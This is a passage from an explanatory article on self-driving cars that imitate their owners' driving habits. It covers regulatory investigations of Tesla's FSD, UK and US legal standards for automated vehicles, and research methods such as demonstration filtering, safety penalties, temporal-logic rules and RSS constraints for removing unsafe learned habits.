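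NHTSA treated the rolling stop as a possible defect even though Tesla had designed it deliberately and drivers had opted in. It would presumably be at least as strict about an equally unsafe habit that a car had learned by accident.

At most roundabouts, a driver may legally enter without stopping if the way is clear. A car trained on a hundred good roundabout runs could therefore learn to keep moving if nobody is coming, then break the law by doing the same at an all-way stop.

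### Red lights and wrong-way driving

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas equipped with FSD. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, which include 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. They fall mainly into these types, with some reports counted under more than one:

| Reported behaviour | Complaints | Crash reports | Media reports |
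|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to stop, or stay stopped, at a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering opposing lanes or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight on from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The complaints and media reports are allegations, while the crash reports come from a federal scheme that requires companies to report certain crashes. In the six red-light cases, a Tesla with FSD engaged entered the junction against the signal and collided with other vehicles, and four of the crashes caused injuries. NHTSA wrote that it had identified incidents in which FSD "induced vehicle behavior that violated traffic safety laws". That statement is stronger than an allegation, but it isn't a finding that the cars have a safety defect. NHTSA made it at the start of a preliminary evaluation, which is meant to establish how often the violations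 happen and how serious they are.

The reports also don't give a rate, so a few dozen incidents could be a lot or very few, depending on how far the cars had driven with FSD switched on. In December, NHTSA asked Tesla for that mileage in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). By then complaints had risen from 44 to 62.

Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026, but NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for some of them to 23 February. Tesla had told the agency that it still had 8,313 records to check by hand. The investigation was still open in March, according to Electrek, and the two sides had held a series of meetings by April, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). (In March, NHTSA moved a different FSD investigation, about driving in poor visibility, to the more advanced stage that typically precedes a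 recall. It covers about 3.2 million vehicles and is easy to confuse with this one.)

Nobody has established imitation as a cause of these violations. NHTSA asked Tesla for the causes and for details of how FSD perceives signals, signs and lane markings, but neither of its documents mentions learning from human drivers. Some of the evidence suggests other causes. Some complainants reported that the car had failed to detect or display the colour of the light correctly. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which is more consistent with a problem in how the software handled that junction than with a general habit. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. In at least some cases, the car stopped completely at the red light before driving through it, which isn't how people usually run a light. Imitation could still have contributed, since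 human drivers sometimes break each of these rules.

### Speeding near schools

In the most recent case, which is at an earlier stage, a petitioner asked NHTSA in September 2026 to investigate Tesla's robotaxis for exceeding the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three links to videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), which opened the agency's review on 9 October, puts the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA counts four incidents and no crashes or injuries.

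NHTSA is reviewing the petition only to decide whether to investigate. It has 120 days from receiving a petition to decide, and Lambert (2026) calculates in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that the decision is due around 21 January 2027. For now the speeding is an allegation supported by a few videos, and NHTSA has not determined whether it happened or why.

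People often speed past schools, so a car that does the same may have learned it from them, but it may also have misread the limit. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) links to a report that a Belgian safety group found Tesla's supervised system often misread the limit. Waymo has had trouble near schools too, and in late 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo cars that failed to slow fully or stop for school buses. To show that a car had learned such behaviour from people, investigators would need to examine the training data, or retrain the system without the suspect examples and see whether the behaviour stopped.

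### Which human the law takes as its measure

Suppose a car has learned from its owner to pull out 2.5 seconds ahead of cyclists. The car does nothing wrong if it is compared with its owner, and if it is compared with the ordinary driver, the answer depends on how many other people do the same. British law uses a stricter comparison. *Statement of safety principles* (2024), which is section 2 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, requires the government to write principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". By that standard, the car should wait for a cyclist if a careful and competent driver would, even if its owner and many other local drivers would go.

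The phrase is already the legal benchmark for human drivers, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. This benchmark differs a good deal from average driving. The average driver's crash record includes crashes by people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a car could match it and still be more dangerous than a careful person. At the Minnesota roundabout exits described earlier, drivers gave way in only 39% of encounters, so a car could match them and still drive past most of the people waiting to cross.

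The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals with traffic rules separately. Under section 1, a vehicle travels "legally" if it has "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". This allows an occasional infraction, perhaps when the car misreads a faded sign, but it is hard to see how it could allow a habit of breaking the same rule every time the road is clear.

The government is still working out what the standard means in practice. It published ten draft principles in June 2026 for a consultation that closed on 9 September (law firm CMS, *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). A ministerial statement, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, groups the behaviour of careful and competent drivers under five themes: control of the vehicle, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules,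 interacting with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. A car that copied an assertive owner might do well on vehicle control but still interact badly with other road users.

Officials will use the principles to decide whether to authorise a vehicle. The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* adds that a regulator might consider them when deciding whether to investigate an incident or impose a sanction. The government plans to have the remaining regulations ready by the second half of 2027. As of June 2026, it had not listed any vehicle as automated under the earlier 2018 law, according to Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026).

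Under American federal law, as NHTSA described it in the rolling-stop case, the test is whether a defect poses an unreasonable risk, and there is no model driver for comparison. State traffic laws apply regardless of how most people drive, so it is no defence that everybody else rolls past the same stop sign.

### Waymo's modelled driver

It is hard to test whether a car drives like a "careful and competent" driver until somebody works out what such a driver would do in a particular situation. Waymo (2026) describes a computer model, Reference Driver (ReD), that is meant to do this for collision avoidance. Waymo uses it to assess how well its own system, the Waymo Driver, avoids crashes. Engineers can run the model through a simulated conflict and compare its response with the automated car's. Unlike learning by demonstration, this approach uses modelled human behaviour to judge the car rather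 than to teach it.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving model with some human limitations. The model estimates another car's distance and speed from how large the car looks and how fast its image grows, and it takes 0.2 seconds to move a foot between the pedals. It initially assumes that other drivers will follow the rules, for example by staying in lane. When another vehicle does something unexpected, a measure of surprise builds up. Once this passes a threshold, the model compares a limited number of new plans and picks the best based on collisions, safety margins, speed, lane position and how harshly it would have to brake or steer.

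The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match how people responded when a car ahead braked suddenly and when an oncoming car crossed into their lane. They then tested it with the same settings on a third situation, in which a car coming from the right failed to give way at a junction. The model closely reproduced what people in a driving simulator had done. The third situation is the most similar to a roundabout, although the researchers didn't test the model on a roundabout itself.

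The model is based on known features of human perception and decision-making, partly because recordings of ordinary driving contain too few near-crashes to learn from. An owner's everyday drives would also contain too few.

The model's match with people in experiments shows that it is realistic, but not that those people were careful and competent. Waymo made that further judgement about its own benchmark. The company says it is working with regulators and standards bodies to agree on how to use such models, and it has released the research code for non-commercial use. ReD also covers only part of what the law requires. A test of collision avoidance probably wouldn't detect a car's habit of rolling past stop signs at empty junctions, because there is no collision to avoid.

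### Who answers for a car that drives like its owner

A driver using a Level 2 system such as FSD is still responsible for obeying traffic law. According to NHTSA's 2025 document, the driver "remains fully responsible at all times." If the car learned from its owner to cut in front of cyclists, and did so under the owner's supervision, the owner would be responsible much as if they had been steering.

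The manufacturer has duties too. In the rolling-stop case, a driver who let the car roll through was potentially breaking state law, but Tesla still had to remove the function, even though the driver had chosen the profile. A manufacturer that let a car learn an unsafe habit from its owner probably couldn't avoid a recall by pointing out that the owner liked it. A driverless robotaxi has no supervising driver to share the responsibility, and any recall would again fall on the manufacturer.

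Supervision is also a weak safeguard against a habit that the car and its owner share. As part of its investigation, NHTSA is examining whether drivers have enough warning and time to step in when FSD does something unexpected. But if the car enters a roundabout ahead of a cyclist, as its owner would have done, the owner may have plenty of time to step in and see no reason to.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, drivers will not be held responsible for what an authorised vehicle does in self-driving mode, according to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* by the law firm Ashfords. Instead, a company called the authorised self-driving entity must answer for how the vehicle drives. A vehicle that can complete whole journeys with nobody in charge will also have an operator. The operator is responsible for tasks such as keeping the vehicle roadworthy and dealing with breakdowns, according to the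 Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

Once a car is authorised, the company would probably have to answer for a style the car learned from its owner, because that style is part of how the vehicle drives. This would give the company a strong reason to limit what its cars can learn. It is less clear what happens if a car keeps learning after officials have authorised it, since a few months with a bold owner could leave it driving differently from the car they approved. In Britain, the driver remains responsible until the car is authorised, whatever it has learned from them.

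## Keeping the driver's style while removing unsafe habits

Engineers can try to stop the car from repeating a driver's unsafe habits by choosing which demonstrations it learns from, limiting the strategies it may infer, training it on something besides imitation, or overriding its choice at the junction. These methods differ in how much of the driver's style they preserve, and most require someone to decide what counts as unsafe.

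### Choosing which runs to learn from

The simplest remedy is to copy only the driver's safe runs. *Imitating a Safe Human Driver Behaviour in Roundabouts Through Deep Learning* (Cervera, Alonso and colleagues, 2020) proposes this for entering single-lane roundabouts. Cameras on the car film the surroundings, and software estimates the positions, speeds and accelerations of nearby vehicles from the video. A second set of algorithms learns from a person's repeated entries, some safe and some unsafe, to mimic the safe ones.

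Somebody has to decide which runs were good. A driver who habitually pulls out in front of cyclists will probably approve the runs where that happens. Judging runs by outcome is hardly stricter, since almost all of them end without a crash. An engineer could instead set a threshold, such as at least two seconds between the two vehicles' use of the same patch of road. That treats all runs alike, but the threshold is still a human judgment, and it misses cases where a cyclist braked early to stay clear of the car. A driving instructor watching the video might notice the cyclist, but the review would take hours and instructors would disagree on some runs.

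Deleting the bad examples can also leave the policy with little or no data for a situation. The driver in the earlier example met ten bicycles at a gap of 2.5 seconds and pulled out in front of nine. If an engineer deletes those nine entries, only one example remains, in which the driver waited. If the driver had pulled out all ten times, no examples would remain, and the policy would have to extrapolate from similar cases. It might treat the bicycle like a car at 2.5 seconds, for which the driver usually waited, or like a bicycle at 4.5 seconds, for which the driver always entered.

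Keeping the nine situations but changing their labels to "wait" would be safer. The engineer then teaches those decisions, and the driver still teaches the rest. Correcting single decisions also makes more sense than discarding whole runs, because a driver who entered badly may still have chosen a sensible lane and left smoothly.

Other drivers can supply the missing examples. Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak (2025), in *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles*, took recordings made by automated cars and treated nearby vehicles as extra demonstrators. They kept only vehicles that stayed in view and within 50 metres throughout, and favoured those that turned a lot. The chance of picking vehicle $i$ is proportional to $e^{h_i/\tau}$, where $h_i$ is its total change of heading in radians and $\tau$ sets how strong the preference is. At $\tau = 0.5$, a car that turns through 1.6 radians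 (about a right angle) is 20 times as likely to be picked as one that turns through 0.1.

They added these trajectories to the training data of PLUTO, an imitation-learning planner, and tested it on a set of difficult simulated scenarios. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Original scenarios | No added vehicles | One added, favouring turns | One added, picked evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
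| 1,000 | 58.6 | 60.3 | 49.6 |
| 10,000 | 62.0 | 72.2 | 72.5 |
| 100,000 | 74.8 | 77.4 | 75.4 |

Most of the gain came from fewer collisions and near misses. Picking vehicles evenly did worst with 1,000 scenarios and best with 10,000, so chance probably explains some of the differences. Still, the choice of whom to copy seems to matter most when data are scarce, as they are for a car with one owner.

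The measure used by Sonmez and colleagues favours vehicles that turn a lot, whether or not they are driven well. They acknowledge that some of the vehicles may have had unsafe drivers, and they leave filtering those out to future work. At a roundabout, the measure would also favour a car that swerves around a cyclist over one that waits at the line, because the waiting car's heading doesn't change. The added data would then have too few examples of drivers refusing gaps, which a car needs in order to learn when to wait. Each trajectory borrowed from another driver also makes the policy a little less like the owner's driving.

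### Limiting what the car can infer

Engineers can also leave the runs unchanged and give unsafe explanations of them a lower probability. *Safety-Aware Bayesian Inference of Personalized Lane Keeping Controllers* (Kim, Park and Han, 2026) applies this approach to a system that steers a car along its lane. The system learns from each driver's runs how far towards the inside of a bend the driver likes to be, and how far ahead the controller should aim at each speed. Many combinations of these settings fit the runs about equally well, so the method calculates a probability for each and drives with the average.

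To make that average safer, the researchers multiply each probability by $e^{-\lambda J}$, where

$$J=\sum_j\left[\frac{c_0-c_j}{c_0}\right]_+^2$$

Here $c_j$ is the smallest distance between the car and the edge of the lane on bend $j$, and $c_0$ is a warning distance of 0.25 metres. The plus sign means that the bracket counts as zero when the car stays further than $c_0$ from the edge. The researchers set $\lambda$ at 225. If a combination brings the car 0.22 metres from the edge on one bend, $J$ is $(0.03/0.25)^2 = 0.0144$, and the combination keeps only $e^{-3.24}$, or about 4%, of its weight.

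Two people drove 16 left-hand bends in a simulator. Without the penalty, the first driver's controller came within 22 centimetres of the edge on two of the bends. The penalty raised those clearances to 27 and 28 centimetres, and changed the match with the driver's path by less than a centimetre on any bend. One driver's settings took 30 hours to stabilise on a consumer graphics card, and the full calculation took 179 hours.

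The researchers then tested both drivers' controllers on three bends they had not used for fitting, with a real steering wheel and control computer connected to a simulated car. On all three bends, the personal controllers followed each driver's path more closely than a generic one, though for one driver the difference on one bend was under a centimetre. They always stayed at least 45 centimetres from the edge. These results show that the learned style works with a physical steering system. They provide little evidence about the penalty, because the bends left plenty of room and the researchers didn't run the unpenalised controllers on the hardware.

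The difficulty for unsafe habits is that the penalty can move a setting only as far as the uncertainty about it allows. Kim and colleagues prove that

$$|\text{change in a setting}|\le \sigma\,\frac{\text{standard deviation of }w}{\text{mean of }w}$$

where $\sigma$ is the uncertainty about the setting before the penalty and $w=e^{-\lambda J}$. They see this as an advantage, because the penalty picks the safer part of the range that the runs support and doesn't override the driver's preference. But an unsafe habit is a preference that the runs may support very firmly.

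For the driver with a critical gap of 3.5 seconds, the engineers might want at least 4. We can then use the same kind of penalty, with a warning threshold of 4 seconds and the same $\lambda$. As before, the uncertainty after $n$ decisions is $1.3/\sqrt{n}$ seconds.

| Decisions recorded | Critical gap without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.5 s | 3.87 s |
| 80 | 3.5 s | 3.69 s |
| 320 | 3.5 s | 3.56 s |

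The penalty corrects the car less as the car learns more about the driver. Engineers could raise $\lambda$ as the recordings accumulate, or rule out from the start any critical gap below 4 seconds. Kim and colleagues use a fixed bound of that kind for one quantity, the preferred position in the lane, which their system limits to within 60 centimetres of the centre.

*A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle et al., 2023) also uses fixed rules, and learns from people's preferences between ways of driving. The rules are written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities may change over time, such as "stay at least 1.5 metres from any cyclist throughout the entry". A trajectory scores positive if it obeys a rule and negative if it breaks it. When there are two rules, the overall score is the smaller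 of the two scores after each is weighted according to the person's preferences.

Suppose the rules at a roundabout are a gap of at least 4 seconds and a clearance of at least 1.5 metres from a cyclist. The score is then

$$\min\big(w_1(\text{gap}-4),\;w_2(\text{clearance}-1.5)\big)$$

with both weights above zero.

| Entry | Gap | Clearance | Score with $w_1=1$, $w_2=1$ | Score with $w_1=1$, $w_2=5$ |
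|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 s | 2.5 m | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 6 s | 1.7 m | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| C | 3.5 s | 3 m | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Changing the weights reverses the order of A and B, so personal taste can decide between them. C's score stays negative under any positive weights, however often the driver takes 3.5-second gaps, because multiplying a negative margin by a positive number leaves it negative. This makes the approach much stricter than a soft penalty, but the car is only as safe as the written rules. If nobody writes a rule about cyclists, changing the weights won't add one. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025) continues this line of work, with applications in robotics and Formula 1.

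### Training on more than imitation

When a driver has stopped for a cyclist, imitation training usually treats a path that ends a metre too far as no worse than one that ends a metre short, even though overshooting is more dangerous. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore added a safety score to the training of an end-to-end driving system.

The network chooses among 8,192 candidate trajectories taken from human driving. For each one, a program measures its similarity to what the human did, and a simulator scores it from 0 to 1 for collisions, staying on the road, progress, time to collision and comfort. The network learns to give each trajectory a probability proportional to

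$$\text{similarity}^{0.1}\times\text{safety score}$$

An invented example shows how strongly the combined formula favours the simulator's safety score. Entering in front of a cyclist, as the driver did, has a similarity of 0.5 and a safety score of 0.2. Waiting has a similarity of 0.01 and a safety score of 0.8. Based on similarity alone, waiting would get 2% of the probability shared between the two actions, but the combined formula gives it 73%.

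The low power on similarity also weakens the driver's style where it is safe. If both options had the same safety score, the one that was 50 times more similar to the driver's choice would get only 60%.

In a second stage, the network learns from pairs of trajectories. One is the best available by the combined measure, and the other is the closest to the human's among those with a safety score below 0.3. Training raises the probability of the first relative to the second, which steers the network away from dangerous trajectories that resemble the human's.

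The researchers tested the system on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real driving recordings. All scores are out of 100.

| Training | Overall | Avoids at-fault collisions | Stays on the road | Time to collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 82.5 | 97.6 | 91.2 | 92.9 | 77.5 |
| Safety score only | 87.2 | 95.3 | 97.3 | 88.7 | 85.9 |
| Both | 88.8 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 93.6 | 84.0 |
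| Both, then pairs | 90.0 | 98.5 | 98.1 | 94.8 | 84.3 |

The human drivers scored 94.8 overall. The network trained only on the safety score had more at-fault collisions than the one trained only to imitate people. Shang and colleagues say this network became aggressive without human examples, and the progress results support that explanation. So human driving includes some caution that the score doesn't measure, and engineers who drop imitation to remove bad habits would lose that caution too.

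The benchmark's overall score is also the score used in training, which favours this method over networks trained only to imitate. On Bench2Drive, where the car's actions affect what happens next, the method's advantage was smaller. It successfully completed 30.6% of routes, compared with 30.0% for the best of four older systems. Two of those four systems drove more comfortably. Neither test used demonstrations from one particular person, so neither shows whether the method would preserve a person's style.

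Another approach is to make sure the network notices what traffic rules depend on. In *RedLight-VLA*, Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) changed the training of a network that plans a path from camera images and a route. Hard braking made up about 1.5% of the recorded frames and pulling away from rest about 2.8%, so mistakes in those frames hardly affected the average error. The researchers gave these frames up to 15 times the normal weight. They also trained the network to report the colour of the relevant traffic light and the position of the stop line, using automatic labels from the car's existing perception software.

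Planned paths crossed the stop line at a red light in 6.8% of the relevant cases, down from 7.3%. False stops at green lights rose from 3.2% to 3.9%. The error in speed at the stop line fell by 12.7%. These tests compared planned paths with recordings rather than letting the network drive. The researchers give no margins of error, so the half-point improvement at red lights may be partly chance.

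A more basic limitation of this approach is that the network still learns to do what the human did, including any unsafe habits. The red-light test counts a crossing as an error only if the human stayed behind the line, so it would miss a violation that the network had copied. If a driver pulls out in front of cyclists, a network that detects cyclists better could copy the habit more precisely. If the driver brakes hard because they approach too fast, giving extra weight to hard braking might also reinforce that habit.

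A human supervisor can correct such mistakes if they recognise them. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, had a person watch a simulated car as it learned to drive through heavy traffic. The screen showed the car's predicted path over the next second, and the person took over if it looked dangerous. From each takeover, the car learned to prefer the person's action to its own, at that moment and at the next four predicted positions, each a tenth of a second apart.

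After 12 minutes of driving (10,000 steps), 2,900 steps of which the person controlled, the car completed 76% of test drives. The human expert completed 95%, the best earlier method that used interventions completed 46%, and a policy cloned from 20,000 steps of human driving completed none. Looking further ahead than about five positions made the results worse because the person's correction no longer suited the later situation.

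One second of warning would often be too little at a roundabout. A simpler version of the predictor, which assumed that all other road users stand still, did nearly as well as the full version in tests with a program as the supervisor (78% success against 81%). It would be useless at a roundabout entry, where the danger comes from approaching vehicles.

The method also assumes that the person's correction is always right, so an owner can't use it to remove a habit they share with the car. A driving instructor could probably correct the habit while leaving alone the lane choices and acceleration that make the car feel like the owner's. This may be the most direct way to separate style from unsafe habits, but it takes hours of an instructor's time, and the instructor's own habits could affect the corrections.

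### Overriding the learned choice on the road

Even a carefully trained policy may produce an unsafe action in a situation nobody anticipated. Engineers can therefore put a safety constraint between the policy and the car's controls to block certain actions, whatever the policy outputs.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a well-known set of such constraints. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Its aim is that the car should never cause a crash, which is different from never being in one. For two cars in the same lane, the rear car must stay far enough back to avoid a collision in the worst case. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the minimum distance, which in slightly simpler notation is

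$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

The rear car travels at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate, $b_{\max}$, and the rear car accelerates at $a$ for the $\rho$ seconds its driver takes to react. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers in that time. The third term is the distance it then needs to stop if it brakes at $b_{\min}$, the weakest braking we can expect from it. The last term is the front car's stopping distance, which gives the rear car that much more room to stop.

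If the distance falls below this minimum, the car must carry out a set response, such as braking. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains formal safety theorems for two cars in one lane, travelling in the same direction or towards each other. At a roundabout, the same-direction case applies once the entering car has joined the lane.

We can use the formula to calculate the gap a driver needs to enter. Suppose the circulating car travels at 8 metres per second, and the entering car starts from rest and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. Both cars are 5 metres long. Let $a$ be 2, $b_{\min}$ 4 and $b_{\max}$ 8 metres per second squared, and let the circulating driver react in half a second. The cars have the least room to spare 3.2 seconds after the entering car sets off, when it is travelling at 6.4 metres per second and the formula requires about 11.8 metres between them. To leave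 that much room, the entering driver needs a gap of almost exactly 4 seconds at the start.

If the circulating driver takes a full second to react, the necessary gap is 4.9 seconds. Half a second is quick for a person who isn't expecting to brake, so a 4-second limit is not extreme. Even a "formal" limit depends a lot on what engineers assume about other people.

We can apply a 4-second limit to the policy learned from the driver whose critical gap is 3.5 seconds. This policy is the logistic curve fitted earlier, with $a=-7$ and $b=2$, and the car accepts each gap at random with the probability given by the curve. The limit sets the probability of accepting any gap shorter than 4 seconds to zero and leaves the other probabilities unchanged.

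| Gap | Chance of entering, as learned | With the 4 s limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | 12% | 0% |
| 3.0 s | 27% | 0% |
| 3.5 s | 50% | 0% |
| 3.9 s | 69% | 0% |
| 4.0 s | 73% | 73% |
| 4.5 s | 88% | 88% |
| 5.0 s | 95% | 95% |

If gaps are spread evenly between 2 and 5 seconds, the limit changes 21% of all decisions from entering to waiting, which removes 42% of the entries. If the car instead always takes the likelier option, it already refuses all gaps under 3.5 seconds, so the limit changes only the decisions about gaps between 3.5 and 4 seconds, or 17% of the total.

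That more consistent car waits only slightly longer when the road is quiet. With 600 vehicles an hour passing at random, the average wait rises from 1.3 to 1.7 seconds. With 1,800 an hour, it rises from 6.0 to 8.8 seconds, which some owners would notice.

Setting a minimum gap leaves much of the driver's style unchanged. The car can still choose the driver's usual lane, pull away as briskly as the driver does, and follow other cars at the same distance if that distance is safe. It also still refuses some gaps longer than the minimum, as the driver did, including 27% of 4-second gaps, which the engineers may not want. A driver who never accepts a gap shorter than 5 seconds would notice no difference.

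A flat 4-second limit would remove some of the driver's strategy, though. One driver in an earlier example accepted 3-second gaps when already rolling and 4-second gaps from a standstill. With the limit, the car would need 4 seconds in both situations, so it would lose a real skill along with the risk. Engineers could keep that skill by applying the limit to the margin left when the car reaches the line, since a rolling car needs less time to join. The limit would also remove differences between bold drivers, so two owners with strict critical gaps of 2.5 and 3.5 seconds would get cars that enter at the same gaps.

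The timing of the override also matters. Suppose the car approaches at 15 mph and the learned policy would accept a predicted gap of 3.7 seconds. Braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, the car needs about 9 metres to stop. If the override acts only at the line, the car will brake too late and end up in the circulating lane, so the override has to check the predicted gap while the car can still stop gently before the line. Once the car is properly in the lane, the rule has to change, because stopping there when the gap shrinks to 3.9 seconds could cause the crash that the limit was meant to prevent.

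The limit can be no more accurate than the car's measurements. If a circulating car is 28 metres away and travelling at 8 metres per second, the gap is 3.5 seconds. If the sensors measure its speed as 7 metres per second, the calculated gap is 4 seconds and the limit allows the waiting car to enter. A cyclist the sensors miss doesn't trigger the limit.

### When the limit also comes from people

Worst-case assumptions can make a car too cautious to drive, so some researchers learn the safety limits from human behaviour. *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations* (Leung, Veer and colleagues, 2022) starts with a calculation that treats driving as a game in which the other driver is trying to cause a collision. On a motorway, this calculation can class a car driving normally in the next lane as a danger, because that car could swerve at any moment.

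The researchers therefore used recorded driving to estimate the limits of how people steer and accelerate when a collision is possible. They then recalculated the danger, assuming the other driver would stay within those limits. The share of possible situations that counted as unsafe fell from 10.9% to 9.8%. The area marked as dangerous also became narrower, which fits how people normally keep to their lanes.

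Any assurance this provides holds only while other drivers stay within the learned limits. Leung and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a separate detector for unusual behaviour. At a roundabout, a circulating driver might go outside the limits by speeding up to close a gap. A car relying on those limits would have entered without allowing for this.

A second difficulty is that the method assumes the recorded drivers were behaving safely. It fits limits closely around what they did, allowing for a few outliers, so those limits can't correct the drivers' habits. Suppose an engineer used the same idea to learn the smallest safe gap from the driver with the 3.5-second critical gap. In 80 decisions about gaps spread between 2 and 5 seconds, that driver would enter about once at a gap below 2.5 seconds. Even if the method discarded that entry as an outlier, the driver would also enter many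 gaps of around 3 seconds, and the learned limit would allow them.

Learning from many drivers helps if only a few have the unsafe habit. *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) describes a way to infer rules from people who mostly obey them. A program first works out how an agent would behave with no rules. Where that agent would benefit from going somewhere the demonstrators avoid, the program infers a rule against going there and writes it in a readable form. In a simple navigation task, the inferred forbidden area overlapped well with the real one (0.86, where 1 is a perfect match). When 10%, 20% or 30% of the demonstrations came from agents that ignored the rule, the boundaries in the learned rule shifted each time.

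A program like this might well infer the rule about giving way on entry, since few drivers at the Richfield roundabout broke it. It would be unlikely to infer a rule about giving way to cyclists at the Minnesota exits, where most drivers did not give way. That rule has to come from outside the recordings, for example from traffic law or a judgement about what a careful and competent driver would do.
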